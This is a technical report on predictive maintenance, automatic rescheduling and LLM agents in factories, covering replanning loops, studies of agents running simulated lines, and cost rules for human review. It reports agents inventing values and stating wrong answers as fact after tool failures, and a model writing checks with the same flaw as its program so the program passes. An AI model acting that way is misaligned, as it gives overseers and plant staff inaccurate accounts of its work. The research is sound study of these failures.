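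More frequent replanning can raise costs. The Bayesian scheduling study simulated chemical plants for 240 hours and replanned from scratch at intervals of one to twelve hours. Shorter intervals usually lowered costs and increased the number of changes. In one of the 20 scenarios, however, replanning every twelve hours gave both the lowest cost and the fewest changes. A scheduler with information about only the next few hours can make a choice that later proves wrong, and each new plan is another chance to do so.

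### A false alarm on M1

Suppose instead that the alarm on M1 at hour 2 is false. The software takes M1 out of service, and job A starts on M3, which is idle and needs no preparation. At hour 3 a technician finds nothing wrong with the bearing, and M1 is available again. Job B occupies M2 until hour 6, as before. Without the alarm, the plant would have finished at hour 10.

| Response at hour 3 | A, first operation | C, first operation | M2 after job B | Makespan |
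|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the old plan | M1, hour 3 to 6 | M1, hour 6 to 10 | A, hour 6 to 8; C, hour 10 to 11 | 11 hours |
| Keep the breakdown plan | M3, hour 2 to 8 | M1, hour 5 to 9 | A, hour 8 to 10; C, hour 10 to 11 | 11 hours |
| Leave A on M3, start C now | M3, hour 2 to 8 | M1, hour 3 to 7 | C, hour 7 to 8; A, hour 8 to 10 | 10 hours |

Restoring the old plan wastes the hour M3 has spent on A, because A has to start again on M1. If the crew also needs an hour to put A's tools back on M1, A runs there from hour 4 to 7 and C from hour 7 to 11, and the makespan is 12 hours. The false alarm then causes one lost hour and switching back causes another.

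Leaving A where it is recovers all the lost time, but this plan is less stable because C starts two hours early and reaches M2 before A. If C's material doesn't arrive until hour 4, the makespan is 11 hours again. A three-hour frozen period would also make it 11 hours, because it would hold C at its planned start of hour 5.

The best response also depends on whether M3 is needed for other jobs. If M3 was due to start a four-hour job D at hour 3, and no other machine can do D, leaving A on M3 delays D until hour 8. A false alarm on M1 can therefore delay a job that doesn't need M1. The plant then finishes at hour 12, whereas restoring the old plan takes 11 hours, or 12 with the set-up.

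Larsen and Pranzo show that if a change in the data is later reversed, the original plan is still the best one, and a plan made in between may be worse. Their result does not measure how often this happens in factories. The simulated scheduler in *Learning-Guided Rolling Horizon Optimization for Long-Horizon Flexible Job-Shop Scheduling* (2025) makes a new plan when a breakdown starts and another when it ends. If a detector reported the breakdowns, every false alarm would trigger two unnecessary plans. At a precision of 9%, about ten out of eleven alarms would be false.

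### Wrong data and wrong repair times

A scheduler can also produce a bad plan when the detector is right but the MES has the wrong status for a machine. The "keep the breakdown plan" row above shows what happens if the MES still lists M1 as broken after the technician has cleared it. C waits for a machine that is already free, and the plant loses an hour. The MES can also list an unavailable machine as free, so the scheduler sends work to it. Suppose M1 is broken until hour 5 and M3 is open for servicing, but the MES lists M3 as idle. The software predicts a makespan of 11 hours, but A's material goes to M3 and has to come back, and the plant finishes at hour 13.

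Underestimating a repair can delay production more than overestimating it. Suppose M3 needs an hour of set-up. If the repair estimate is six hours, the plant will move A to M3, and if the repair then takes only half an hour, the plant finishes at 11 hours instead of 10.5. If the estimate is half an hour, the plant will wait, and if the repair then takes six hours, it finishes at 16 hours instead of 13. But if somebody corrects that estimate by hour 3, the crew can still set up M3, start A there at hour 4 and finish at hour 13, which saves three hours.

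These figures are worked examples. The closest experiment is again by Larsen and Pranzo, who varied the durations they gave the solver for uncertain operations but did not test repair times. Guesses in the middle of the range worked best in the job shop, but somewhat lower ones often did better on the single machine.

### Missing constraints

If the model lacks a constraint, every new plan will be wrong in the same way, so replanning more often does not help. The SLAB plans that ignored curing and drying had this fault. In an example with five modules, a first-come, first-served rule produced a 113-hour plan, but adding those waits afterwards more than doubled it to 243 hours. The same rule produced a 206-hour plan when it included the waits from the start, so ignoring them had also put the work in a poor order.

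SLAB also sets a minimum wait after each coat of paint but no maximum, so it can't represent a deadline for applying the next coat. A module could sit too long between coats, which might reduce its quality, without breaking any rule in the model. This risk is inferred from the model's design, and the study doesn't report that it occurred.

### Objectives that reward the wrong thing

Rescheduling software can have a flawed objective even if all its constraints are correct. Stevenson and colleagues avoided one such mistake in their simulation. They considered rewarding the software only for finished jobs, but some jobs take longer than the period it plans at one time. The software would have received no reward for starting those jobs, so they might never have progressed. The researchers instead rewarded every step, with more weight on the later ones.

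Repeated rescheduling can also delay maintenance for too long. Say M1 needs half an hour of greasing. Doing it before C makes the plan half an hour longer, while doing it after hour 9, when M1 has finished its jobs, adds no time. Software that minimises the makespan will schedule it for the later time. One such delay is sensible, but if a new job for M1 arrives at hour 8, the software will move the greasing after that job too, and a steady flow of orders can postpone it until the bearing fails. The plant can prevent this by giving the greasing a deadline that the scheduler must meet.

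Quality suffers when the objective counts all parts, including defective ones. If a plant runs its machines faster and makes 10,200 parts a day instead of 10,000, output rises by 2%. But if the share of defective parts also rises from 0.1% to 3%, the number of good parts falls from 9,990 to 9,894. Both this example and the postponed greasing are inferences from how optimisation works, but Lassoued and colleagues observed a milder version in simulation when they rewarded keeping machines busy.

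### When the detector and the scheduler react to each other

A new plan changes the load, speed and product on each machine, which affects the detector's readings. In the simulated rolling mill, Wojak-Strzelecka and colleagues found that their detectors flagged healthy new products. They warn that such false alarms lead to stoppages and unnecessary maintenance. They did not connect their detectors to a scheduler, and the scheduling studies above used simulated breakdowns instead of a detector's output. The loops below are therefore inferred from studies that observed each half separately.

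A fault detector and a scheduler can keep a job moving between machines even when both programs work as designed. In the simplest loop, a false alarm on M1 makes the scheduler move job A to M3. M3's detector has learned from M3's usual jobs, which draw less current than A, so it raises an alarm an hour later. M1 has been cleared by then, and the scheduler moves A back. If M1's detector raises another false alarm after an hour, A returns to M3. A needs three unbroken hours on M1 or six on M3, so if it has to start again after each move, it can't finish while the loop continues.

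A second loop can hide a real fault. A worn bearing might run at 68°C under a heavy job and 63°C under a light one, with an alarm limit of 66°C. When the alarm goes off, the scheduler replaces the heavy job with a light one, the temperature falls, and the alarm clears. The scheduler then brings the heavy job back. Each time the alarm clears, the bearing appears to have recovered, although only the load has changed.

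Frequent replanning can also leave machines unmonitored. If a detector holds back its alarms for half an hour after each changeover, a machine with four changeovers a day goes unmonitored for two hours, and a machine with one every hour goes unmonitored for half the day. Wojak-Strzelecka and colleagues point out that a detector that updates itself instead of pausing can misclassify a failure as a healthy change and adapt to it, and every new plan gives such a detector another change to adapt to.

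Some companies may already run such loops. In *The Real Constraint on Agentic AI Is the Control Logic Around It*, Panigrahi (2026) writes that factory systems now detect a failing bearing, order the part and change the schedule without an operator. He warns that the effects of a wrong decision can build up unnoticed until they appear as scrap, downtime or a missed order. Panigrahi co-founded a company that sells software to manufacturers, and he names no plant where this has happened.

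Automatic rescheduling also makes such errors harder to find in the records. If the software takes work off a machine after every alarm, a machine that would have failed may keep running, just as a healthy one would, and the production data will look the same in both cases. Somebody has to inspect the machine to learn whether the alarm was right.

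## Language-model agents that diagnose faults and reroute work

A language-model agent can try to work out why a bearing is hot and which machine should take over the affected machine's work, neither of which an anomaly score shows. Plants can use such an agent in two ways. The agent can write a PLC program or a scheduling rule, which engineers test so that they can catch errors before the plant uses it. It can also operate live machines by calling their functions, such as "move plate" or "insert block", and choose each call after receiving the result of the last one. An error in a live call takes effect at once.

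### The case for agents that operate machines

Conventional control software responds only to conditions that its programmers anticipated. In *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing*, Köhle, Anicic and colleagues (2026) argue that such software misses silent faults, in which a machine reports success although nothing has physically happened. They say engineers cannot list these faults in advance. An agent can instead compare the factory's expected and actual states, infer which part has failed and reroute the work, without code written for that failure.

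In *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, Xia (2026) argues that rule-based systems cannot adapt to conditions outside their predefined scenarios and that changing them requires scarce experts. Xia also accepts that agents depend on precise digital models of the plant and that people still have to intervene in safety-critical conditions.

The argument for using agents is weaker when there is a single silent fault, because a general rule can cover faults that nobody listed. For example, a program could mark a section of conveyor as blocked whenever a plate has not moved after two commands, whatever the cause. Agents have more to offer when several things go wrong together or when nobody has written a suitable response.

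### The Siemens and Munich experiment

Köhle and colleagues at Siemens and the Technical University of Munich published a test of live agents in October 2026. They simulated a small demonstration line in which a hexagonal conveyor connects six modules. One module supplies plates, two put wooden blocks on them, one inspects the product, one removes the blocks from rejected products, and one hands finished products to a delivery vehicle.

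The agents ran on a compressed version of Gemma4:31B, an open-weight model with about 31 billion parameters. The compressed version fits on one workstation. Before each decision, software gave the model a summary of where the plates were and what the inspections had found. The software also hid any function that was physically impossible at that moment, such as inspecting a plate that was not in the inspection module.

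The researchers compared three arrangements. In the first, a single agent controlled everything. In the second (peer-to-peer), six module agents sent each other messages, and each moved plates along its own edge of the conveyor. In the third, a central coordinator ran the conveyor and delegated the other work to six module agents. Each arrangement attempted each of the nine tasks ten times. The table gives the share of runs that delivered the order.

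| Task | Single agent | Peer-to-peer | Coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5: single orders, including an empty magazine and one defective block | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 6: two orders at once | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| 7: the first assembly module holds only defective blocks | 100% | 90% | 20% |
| 8: the first assembly module returns "success" but places no blocks | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| 9: a conveyor section returns "success" but does not move the plate | 40% | 50% | 100% |
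| Average | 93% | 93% | 87% |

The averages look high partly because five of the nine tasks were easy for every arrangement. On the last three tasks, which tested hidden faults, the averages were 80%, 80% and 63%. Ten runs are too few to distinguish 40% from 50%, although the coordinator's lead on the conveyor is larger than chance would usually produce.

Köhle and colleagues did not compare the agents with a conventional program, so the results do not show that the tasks needed a language model. The simulation also had no sensor noise or network delays. The paper cites a system by Zhao and colleagues in which language-model agents negotiated over machines on a physical shop floor. Still, far more of the evidence on live agents comes from simulation than from real equipment.

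### Why each arrangement failed where it did

The coordinator failed eight of its ten runs with the defective blocks. It went back and forth between the assembly and inspection agents without recognising that it should use the other assembly module. The failed runs lasted 17.5 minutes on average and used about two million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, before time ran out. The two successful runs needed 258 and 292 function calls, whereas an agent given the fault information at the start could have finished in 18 calls.

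The tokens for such a run would cost about $0.26 at cloud prices. Stopping a production line for the same 17.5 minutes would cost about $230,000, based on the average hourly cost in the Siemens downtime survey.

Trying again is the right response to one bad block, and it solved task 5 in every run. It stops being reasonable when the failures continue. Suppose 5% of products from a healthy module fail inspection, every product from a module with defective blocks fails, and 1% of modules have defective blocks. After n failures in a row, the probability that the module's blocks are defective is

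0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05ⁿ)

This gives 17% after one failure, 80% after two and 99% after three, if failures at a healthy module are independent. A simple counter could therefore force a change of module after the third failure. The single agent solved the task all ten times without such a counter. In one run, the agent suggested in its written reasoning that it try the other module in case the first was producing defective blocks.

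The coordinator's instructions may have contributed to the loop, because they specified which module handles each type of block and where to send a plate after inspection. Köhle and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they don't explain the coordinator's three failures on task 8. Some of its successful runs on that task took up to 230 calls, which suggests similar looping.

The coordinator had the advantage on the conveyor fault because it controlled the belt itself and left assembly and inspection to other agents. When the plate did not move, the coordinator sent it round the hexagon in the other direction.

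The single agent also controlled the whole belt, but it had to manage assembly, inspection, recycling and delivery in the same loop. The success messages contradicted the plate's position, so the agent retried many times in a row. As the record of calls and results grew, it often reached its limit on function calls without identifying the belt as the cause.

In the peer-to-peer arrangement, each agent controlled only one edge of the belt, and none could replan the whole route. To send the plate the other way, several agents had to learn about the blockage and change their plans, and the diagnosis became less clear as it passed between them. Köhle and colleagues acknowledge that a single central conveyor puts this arrangement at a disadvantage, so it might do better in a plant with several independent transport routes.

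### What a stronger model could fix

For every task, at least one arrangement succeeded in all ten runs with the same small model, Gemma4:31B. The model was therefore capable of each diagnosis, and many of the failures came from how the designers divided the work. A stronger model might still send clearer messages to other agents and cope better with a long, contradictory record, which would help the single agent on the conveyor. But no model can reliably infer a plate's position if the plant does not measure it.

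To test whether this information helped, Köhle and colleagues removed the summary of the factory's state from the single agent's input. The agent's average solve rate fell from 93% to 88%, and on the conveyor fault it solved two runs instead of four. Differences this small could be due to chance, but it is also plausible that the agent did worse because, without the summary, it can't tell a broken belt from its own mistake about where the plate is.

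The simulation provided the plate's true position, but a real plant would need working sensors along the belt to determine it. If the plant's software instead updated the position whenever the conveyor returned "success", the summary would contain the same error and the agent would have no information with which to detect it.

In tests outside factories, agents also miss faults that come without an error message. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, inserted faults into software tools for tasks such as travel booking and file handling. The test used Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3 models, each with and without extended reasoning. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, but in only 59% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 27% of trials with no inserted fault, although some of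 the tools in those trials produced real errors.

Reasoning models noticed fewer faults than their non-reasoning counterparts, changed their plans more often, and completed about as many tasks. Instructing agents to check every result made no clear difference. After a fault, agents called the same tool at least three times in a row in up to 22% of trials, depending on the type of fault, though they seldom repeated exactly the same call.

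*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) reports a November 2026 test in which recovery varied widely by model. After a tool failed, Llama-3.1-8B reached the correct answer in 19% of runs, Llama-3.1-70B in 33%, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 63% and DeepSeek-V4 in 68%. How often agents stated wrong answers as fact depended more on the type of fault. Such answers accounted for 38% of results when a tool returned incomplete data and 15% when it refused access. Even DeepSeek-V4 gave them in 27% of runs with incomplete data.

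*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) similarly finds that agents report a failure honestly when it is explicit in the input, but mostly invent values when they have to infer it. In a factory, a position sensor that triggers an explicit "plate has not moved" error could therefore help more than a better model. None of the models in these tests is among the strongest now available, and the strongest may well make fewer such errors.

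Coordination remained a problem with a newer model. In *Factory-simulator*, Wodecki, Godlewski and Chojna (2026) used OpenAI's gpt-6.1-terra, at low reasoning effort, for three agents that planned, bought materials and reviewed decisions in a simulated electronics factory. In a steady market, the agents shipped 22% of ordered units on time, compared with 66% for a conventional optimiser that replanned each period from the same disclosed information.

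Wodecki and colleagues also ran the agents twice through the same supply outage under identical conditions. One run earned slightly more than the optimiser and the other far less. These were single runs with little reasoning effort, and the agents were running a business rather than diagnosing a machine. Still, a plant that relied on such agents would need to know how much their decisions vary between runs.

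### Agents that write programs and scheduling rules

As an alternative to live control, Köhle and colleagues suggest that agents could work out a sequence of calls in simulation, and an engineer could approve it before it runs on real machines. This avoids waiting for a model to respond during production, but the tests have to catch the model's mistakes.

*PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested AI-written programs for programmable logic controllers (PLCs) on 100 tasks in a simulated plant. GPT-5.5's programs completed 84% of easy cases and 25% of hard ones, in which separate jobs share equipment. In 37% of the cases where a program passed an initial check of its format and connections, it still failed the task or broke a safety constraint.

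A typical program error is to close a gripper, wait a fixed time and then lift. If the gripper takes longer than usual to close, it rises without the part, even though the commands are in the right order. Checks written by a model can also contain the same mistake as the program. In one case, GPT-5.5 wrote both a program and its checks as if the receiving device had to confirm that it held a part before the first device let go. The program passed these checks, but in the simulated plant it waited forever because the confirmation could come only after the release.

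Developers already use agents for this work. *SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reviews the specification, compiles the program and runs it before accepting it. On average, 73% of its programs passed these checks. The researchers have applied the agent in software from the robot maker KUKA and report a 45% gain in development efficiency. When Kim and colleagues adapted this method and three others to their benchmark, none was consistently better than asking GPT-5.5 directly.

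Language models can also prepare a scheduling problem for a conventional solver. In *Agentic AI-Assisted Modeling for Production Scheduling*, 15% of the scripts generated with a single model call ran correctly, compared with 59% of those generated by several cooperating agents. Problems that closely link production and internal transport remained difficult.

The most detailed study of rule design is *LLM-Guided Heuristic Design from Simulation Traces* (Li and Li, 2026). Li and Li simulated three production lines served by automated vehicles and scored each set of rules from 0 to 100 for output, quality, cost and vehicle use. A manager agent searched the records of a poor run for bottlenecks, other agents rewrote the rules, and the software kept a new version only if it raised the average score over ten simulated runs.

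With Gemini-3.1-Pro, the best attempt raised the score from 62.5 to 78.6. The records showed that vehicles often ran until their batteries were empty and travelled long distances without a load. The agents made the vehicles charge earlier and favour nearby tasks, which accounted for almost half the gain. In later versions, the agents prioritised clearing finished work so heavily that they left the first stations short of material, then corrected the balance.

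The best final rules beat a conventional optimiser, fixed rules and search methods in all 100 matched simulations, and stayed ahead when the researchers added random equipment faults. But none of the competing methods could control charging, so the comparison exaggerates the benefit of the language model. The simulation records also mattered less than the paper's title suggests. Across five attempts, the average score was 77.5 with them and 76.2 without them, while the competing methods scored in the low 60s. The records helped a smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, somewhat more. The researchers also tested GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.

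Li and Li revise rules only between simulated runs, so engineers can inspect and test each version before using it. *DSevolve* also has the language model write rules in advance, so the plant can respond to a disruption without waiting for the model.

### Language models that schedule directly

A language model can also write the new schedule itself. In *DScheLLM*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained Huawei's OpenPangu Embedded-7B on 20,000 small examples prepared with a conventional solver. They then gave it a standard problem with six jobs on six machines and added disruptions such as maintenance or a cancelled job.

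In its fast mode, the model wrote the revised schedule directly. Of 30 schedules, 14 were optimal, 8 were valid but longer than necessary, and 8 were impossible to carry out. A schedule is impossible if, for example, it puts two jobs on one machine at the same time. Software can detect an invalid schedule immediately, but the plant still needs another plan.

In its slow mode, the model translated several disruptions into a structured problem and passed it to a solver. The solver could read all the outputs, but they could still describe the disruptions wrongly. When the model had to choose a mode itself, it chose the slow one for only 10 of the 30 cases that needed it. A solver handles a problem this small very quickly, so the model helps here mainly by interpreting disruptions described in ordinary language.

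Hand-written rules can do better when engineers know which disruptions to expect. In *Phase-Aware Guidance Injection for Recurrent MAPPO in Assembly-Line Disruption Recovery*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated a five-station assembly line with machine faults, absent workers and urgent orders. Advice from a second source raised or lowered the action scores of a policy trained by reinforcement learning. For example, if "A on M3" scored 1 and "A on M1" scored 2, adding 2 to the score for "A on M3" would put it ahead.

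| Source of advice | Time steps to clear late work | Jobs finished on time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.10 | 84.9% |
| Language model (Qwen-plus) | 6.19 | 87.1% |
| Hand-written rules | 5.27 | 89.3% |

The rules performed best in all three sets of simulated disruptions. The language model still helped, so it could be useful where nobody has time to write or maintain rules. The experiment does not test the proponents' strongest case, because all three types of disruption were known in advance.

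*DynaSchedBench* (Cao, Yuan and Liu, 2026) found that most of the language-model agents it tested did not consistently beat strong dispatching rules. Giving the agents full details of the problem's structure could lead to worse decisions than giving them a short summary. For the conveyor fault, one accurate position reading would be more useful than a complete description of the factory.

### Agents that replan together

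Several agents can share the work of replanning, but they need a rule for when to stop. *ALAS* (2025) describes language-model agents that repeatedly check and revise a schedule until it is valid. *From Detection to Action* (2026) describes simulating each recovery plan before it is used. Both methods prevent invalid schedules from reaching the machines. However, the Siemens coordinator also checked its work through inspection, but still repeated the same failed response until time ran out.

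The *CASCADE* system starts with a small group of agents and widens its search only if they cannot repair the schedule. It prevents endless loops by limiting messages and time. In the version Bi tested, each agent represents a machine or a mobile robot and uses conventional optimisation, not a language model.

Bi tested this in a simulated chip factory with 20 machines and 6 robots. Replanning was much faster and used fewer messages than with central coordination. In five trials, the average number of damaged products fell from 7.0 to 3.8 when the agents considered the risk of further delays and breakdowns before accepting work. The study did not test a fixed group of agents, so it does not show how much of the benefit came from widening the search gradually. If an agent finds no machine that can take the work, it can pass the problem to a central controller or a human manager.

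## When the system may act without asking

When an agent finds a machine that can take the work, the plant needs a rule on whether the software may move the job at once or has to ask first.

### Degrees of delegation

Several levels of automation lie between advisory and closed-loop operation. In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described a scale of ten levels, and PetroWiki, an encyclopedia for petroleum engineers, lists a revised scale of eight. The table applies the main levels to the breakdown of M1, where the software plans to move job A to the spare machine M3. It also includes action within limits, which combines two of the levels.

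| Degree | What the software does | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Suggests one or more plans | A waits |
| Approval | Moves A once the planner agrees | A waits |
| Veto | Announces the move and makes it after two minutes unless the planner objects | A moves |
| Action within limits | Moves A at once if the move is within set limits, and otherwise asks | A moves only if the limits allow it |
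| Report afterwards | Moves A and then informs the planner | A moves |
| Full autonomy | Moves A without informing anyone | A moves |

The last column matters most on a night shift, when the planner may be away from the screen. An unanswered message wastes production time if the system needs approval, but lets a wrong move go ahead if the system acts unless vetoed. Acting unless vetoed is therefore a form of closed-loop operation, even though a person can still intervene.

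An automated system that acts without asking needs an operating envelope, a stated set of limits on what it may do. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a simple version in which an agent asks a person before acting when its chance of success is below a threshold, the action is irreversible, or the action would exceed a budget. With a budget of two machine-hours, the software could use an hour of M3's idle time for set-up but would have to ask before scrapping a part or replanning the week.

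A plant can choose the degree of automation separately for each function, such as analysing data or carrying out an action, as Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. For example, the bearing alarm could run without supervision while the new schedule still needs approval.

Companies do not always make clear which degree of autonomy they mean. Jung (2025), in *Factory 2030 runs on more than code*, describes scheduling agents that reshuffle shifts and reassign workers in real time, but says that operators remain in control and that agents defer when their confidence is low. Jung, who heads Bosch's factory-software business, reports that a single agent can save about €1 million per plant a year, but does not say how much of that saving depends on the agent acting without approval.

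### The argument for acting alone

The case for letting the system act alone rests on four premises:

1. Waiting for a person is costly.
2. The system decides at least as well as the staff.
3. Its errors are limited or reversible.
4. It can recognise when these conditions no longer hold.

If an action meets all four conditions, a reviewer adds delay and prevents little harm. Some actions in a plant may meet them when others don't, so each type of action needs to be assessed separately.

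### Is waiting costly?

A line that stops for five minutes while a planner approves a new schedule loses about $65,000, based on Siemens' average of about $13,000 a minute.

After a sudden stop in the two-machine plant, a planner who takes 15 minutes to approve moving A delays the end of the work from hour 11 to hour 11.25. After the vibration warning, however, M1's bearing had at least 15 hours left and the machine had only nine hours of work, so the planner could have taken an hour to decide without delaying anything. The case for automatic action is therefore weaker when predictive maintenance gives early warning, as it is meant to, because waiting for approval then often causes no delay.

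Reviews also delay each other. *Queue & AI* (2026), a mathematical study of people checking AI output, includes the extra waiting that each review causes for other tasks. Suppose one planner needs five minutes per alarm on average, and both the alarms and the review times vary at random. In the simplest queueing model, the average time from alarm to answer is

review time / (1 − share of the planner's time spent on reviews)

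With six alarms an hour, the planner is busy half the time and an answer takes 10 minutes, rising to 30 minutes with ten alarms an hour. If the detector's precision is 9%, about nine of those ten alarms are false. A better detector may therefore shorten the wait more than removing the planner would, without the added risk.

### Does the system decide as well as the staff?

Whether the system may act without asking depends on how much harm each kind of error does, as well as on how accurate the system is. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* proposes comparing the expected loss from a person's errors with that from an automatic system's errors, given how often failures occur.

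Suppose M1 has a fault in 1% of checks. A detector misses 5% of faults and raises a false alarm in 1% of healthy cases. A technician misses 20% of faults but raises a false alarm in only 0.2% of healthy cases. Each false alarm costs $2,000.

| Cost of a missed fault | Expected cost per check, detector | Expected cost per check, technician |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $70 | $204 |
| $5,000 | $22 | $14 |

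The detector is the better choice if a missed fault would wreck the machine, and the technician is the better choice if it would only spoil a few parts.

There is little evidence on whether learned rescheduling policies do better or worse than experienced planners, because the simulation studies compared them only with dispatching rules, solvers and search methods. Planners also know things that the software may not, such as which technician is off sick.

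Ford found that its automated quality systems were not enough without experienced engineers. Charles Poon, its head of vehicle hardware engineering, said the company had mistakenly thought that introducing AI and adjusting its design requirements would produce a high-quality product (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *Ford Rehires 350 Engineers After Finding AI Alone Wasn't Enough*). Ford hired about 350 engineers over three years, some of them former employees. It also wants them to mentor younger workers and get more out of its AI tools (Rogelberg, *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers*, 2026). In June 2026, Ford ranked first among mass-market brands in the J.D. Power quality study for the first time in 16 years (The Next Web, *Ford had to rehire 350 engineers*, 2026).

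That ranking does not isolate the engineers' effect, and much of their work is on design, before a part reaches the factory. The case is evidence against replacing experts with AI, but it offers little evidence about whether a planner would choose a better machine for job A.

### Are its errors limited or reversible?

Some wrong actions can be undone with little lost time. When a false alarm sent job A to M3, the plant could lose no time or up to two hours, depending on what it did next. Scrapping a good part or shipping a defective one can't be undone.

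Small errors can also build on each other. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers a formula for this. Let a be the share of actions that nobody reviews, r the cost of reviewing one action, h the expected harm from an unreviewed action, and β a measure of how strongly unreviewed errors compound. The expected cost per action is

T = r(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

If errors don't compound (β = 0), the cheapest policy is to review every action when the expected harm, h, is greater than the review cost, r, and none when it is smaller. If errors do compound, the best share of actions to leave unreviewed is (r − h) / (2βh), as long as the result is between 0 and 1. In the paper's example, a plant should leave 78% of actions unreviewed when the expected harm is about a third of the review cost, but only 8% when it is 80% of the review cost.

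The paper presents the formula as a conceptual model and does not estimate it from data. The formula implies that some review can be worthwhile even when each error, taken alone, costs less than checking for it. Each of Job A's trips between M1 and M3 is cheap, for example, but the trips never end. A plant can keep some errors from adding up this way by restricting what the software may do. A limit of one automatic move per job would stop Job A's loop.

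### Can it recognise when to stop?

The evidence is weakest on when a system may act without asking. Such a system has to recognize a situation it can't handle and ask a person for help, and tests of AI models suggest that many can't do this reliably.

Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, studied a simulated robot arm that has failed at a task and can either act on its own diagnosis or ask a person. A correct repair costs 1 unit, a wrong repair costs 11, and a question costs 3. The person's answer is right 80% of the time, unhelpful 15% of the time and wrong 5% of the time. If p is the chance that the robot's diagnosis is right, the expected costs are

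acting: p + 11(1 − p) = 11 − 10p

asking: 6 − 1.5p

A robot that is right 40% of the time should ask, because asking costs 5.4 units and acting without asking costs 7.0. At 80% accuracy, it should act without asking, because that costs 3.0 units and asking costs 4.8. The two costs are equal at about 59% accuracy, but this threshold changes with the cost of the question itself. If the question costs 1 unit, the robot should ask whenever its accuracy is below 82%. If it costs 10 units, the robot should never ask.

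None of the six open models in the test followed this pattern. Three asked every time, regardless of the burden of asking, and Llama-3.2-11B asked in only 19% to 29% of cases, even when the burden was low. Stated confidence was no guide either. For failed grasps, Qwen2.5-VL-7B always reported a confidence of 50 out of 100, and Cosmos-Reason2-8B always reported 100, even when it answered that the cause could not be determined.

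None of the six models diagnosed failed grasps from camera images better than always guessing the most common cause. Four of them beat that baseline after receiving the robot's force readings as text. A factory agent could likewise check another sensor before interrupting a planner.

These were small models with 7 to 16 billion parameters. Stronger models may choose better, but greater accuracy does not guarantee it. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answered more questions correctly than a 32-billion-parameter model, but its stated confidence was further from its real success rate, with a calibration error of 0.248 against 0.125 (0 is a perfect match). *Act or Escalate?* (2026) found that telling language models the downsides of acting and escalating affected their choices only when they used extended reasoning.

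A separate check looks more promising than a model's own stated confidence. *Pinocchio* (2026) uses a second program to estimate whether a language model's answer is correct. In many cases the model's stated confidence was 100% while the program estimated a chance below 1% that the answer was correct, and the model was wrong in all of them. That test did not involve machines or production schedules. Pathak and Krishna recommend using measured accuracy and stated costs to decide when the system should ask, which a plant can do with ordinary software outside the model.

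### A rule for when review pays

The four premises come together in one inequality. Let p be the chance that a proposed action is wrong, L the loss that stopping a wrong action avoids, and c the chance that the reviewer catches it. Let D be the cost of the delay, f the chance that the reviewer rejects a good action, and G the gain then lost. Review pays when

p × c × L > D + (1 − p) × f × G

The left side is the average loss that review prevents. The right side is what review costs, including good actions that it blocks.

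Suppose p = 2%, c = 60%, D = $1,000 and f = 0. If a wrong action loses $50,000, review prevents an average loss of 0.02 × 0.6 × $50,000 = $600, which is less than the $1,000 cost of delay. If a wrong action loses $500,000, review prevents an average loss of $6,000, which is more than the delay costs. The break-even loss is $1,000 / 0.012, or about $83,000.

Reviewers who block good actions raise the break-even loss. If they reject 5% of good actions and each would have gained $20,000, the right side grows by $980 and the break-even loss roughly doubles to $165,000. The 60% rate at which reviewers catch errors is only an assumption.

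The cost of delay varies far more than the other terms. The next table keeps p, c and f the same, assumes a five-minute review and uses Siemens' downtime costs for the two stopped lines.

| While the planner decides | Cost of the delay | Review pays if a wrong action loses more than |
|---|---|---|
| The line keeps running, and only the planner's time is lost, at $60 an hour | $5 | $420 |
| A line in a consumer goods plant stands still | $3,000 | $250,000 |
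| A line in a large car plant stands still | $192,000 | $16 million |

The same action can therefore need review in one plant but not in another, or before the line stops but not after.

The chance of error, p, also depends on the action. If the software stops a machine on every alarm and only 9% of alarms indicate real faults, p is 91%. With a delay cost, D, of $1,000, review saves money if a wrong stop costs more than about $1,800. It is easy to get this calculation wrong by using the software's average error rate across all actions for one risky type, or by omitting from D the harm that a real fault does during the review.

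The rule can also be used to compare approval with a veto. Suppose a consumer goods line stands still while the software waits. Approval takes ten minutes on average, and a veto window lasts two. However, the planner sees only 40% of the veto messages in time, so the catch rate falls from 60% with approval to 24% with a veto.

| Loss from a wrong action | Average net gain from approval | Average net gain from a veto |
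|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $0 | $1,200 |
| $2 million | $18,000 | $8,400 |

The veto is better for the smaller loss and approval for the larger one. They break even at about $670,000.

Researchers have derived similar rules for other work. For software that reads financial documents, *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves that review has the lower expected loss when

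q < 1 − e − k/L

where q is the chance that the software is right, e the chance of an error after review, k the cost of review and L the loss from an error. With the first set of numbers above, q is 98% and e is 0.8%, because the reviewer misses 40% of the 2% that are wrong. The right side is 97.2% for a loss of $50,000 and 99% for $500,000, so this rule gives the same two answers. It follows that no single confidence threshold suits every action.

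*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) shows that a planner with time for only a few reviews should take the cases with the largest expected saving. It also shows that review improves accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often than the software on the cases they receive. If the software gets 98% of routine moves right, a planner who decides each one afresh and is right 95% of the time would lower accuracy.

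These rules all use averages. A company that could not survive a $16 million loss shouldn't accept a small chance of one just because acting quickly is better on average. The rule also leaves out injuries, as does the break-even precision for alarms.

### The distillation column at ENEOS Materials

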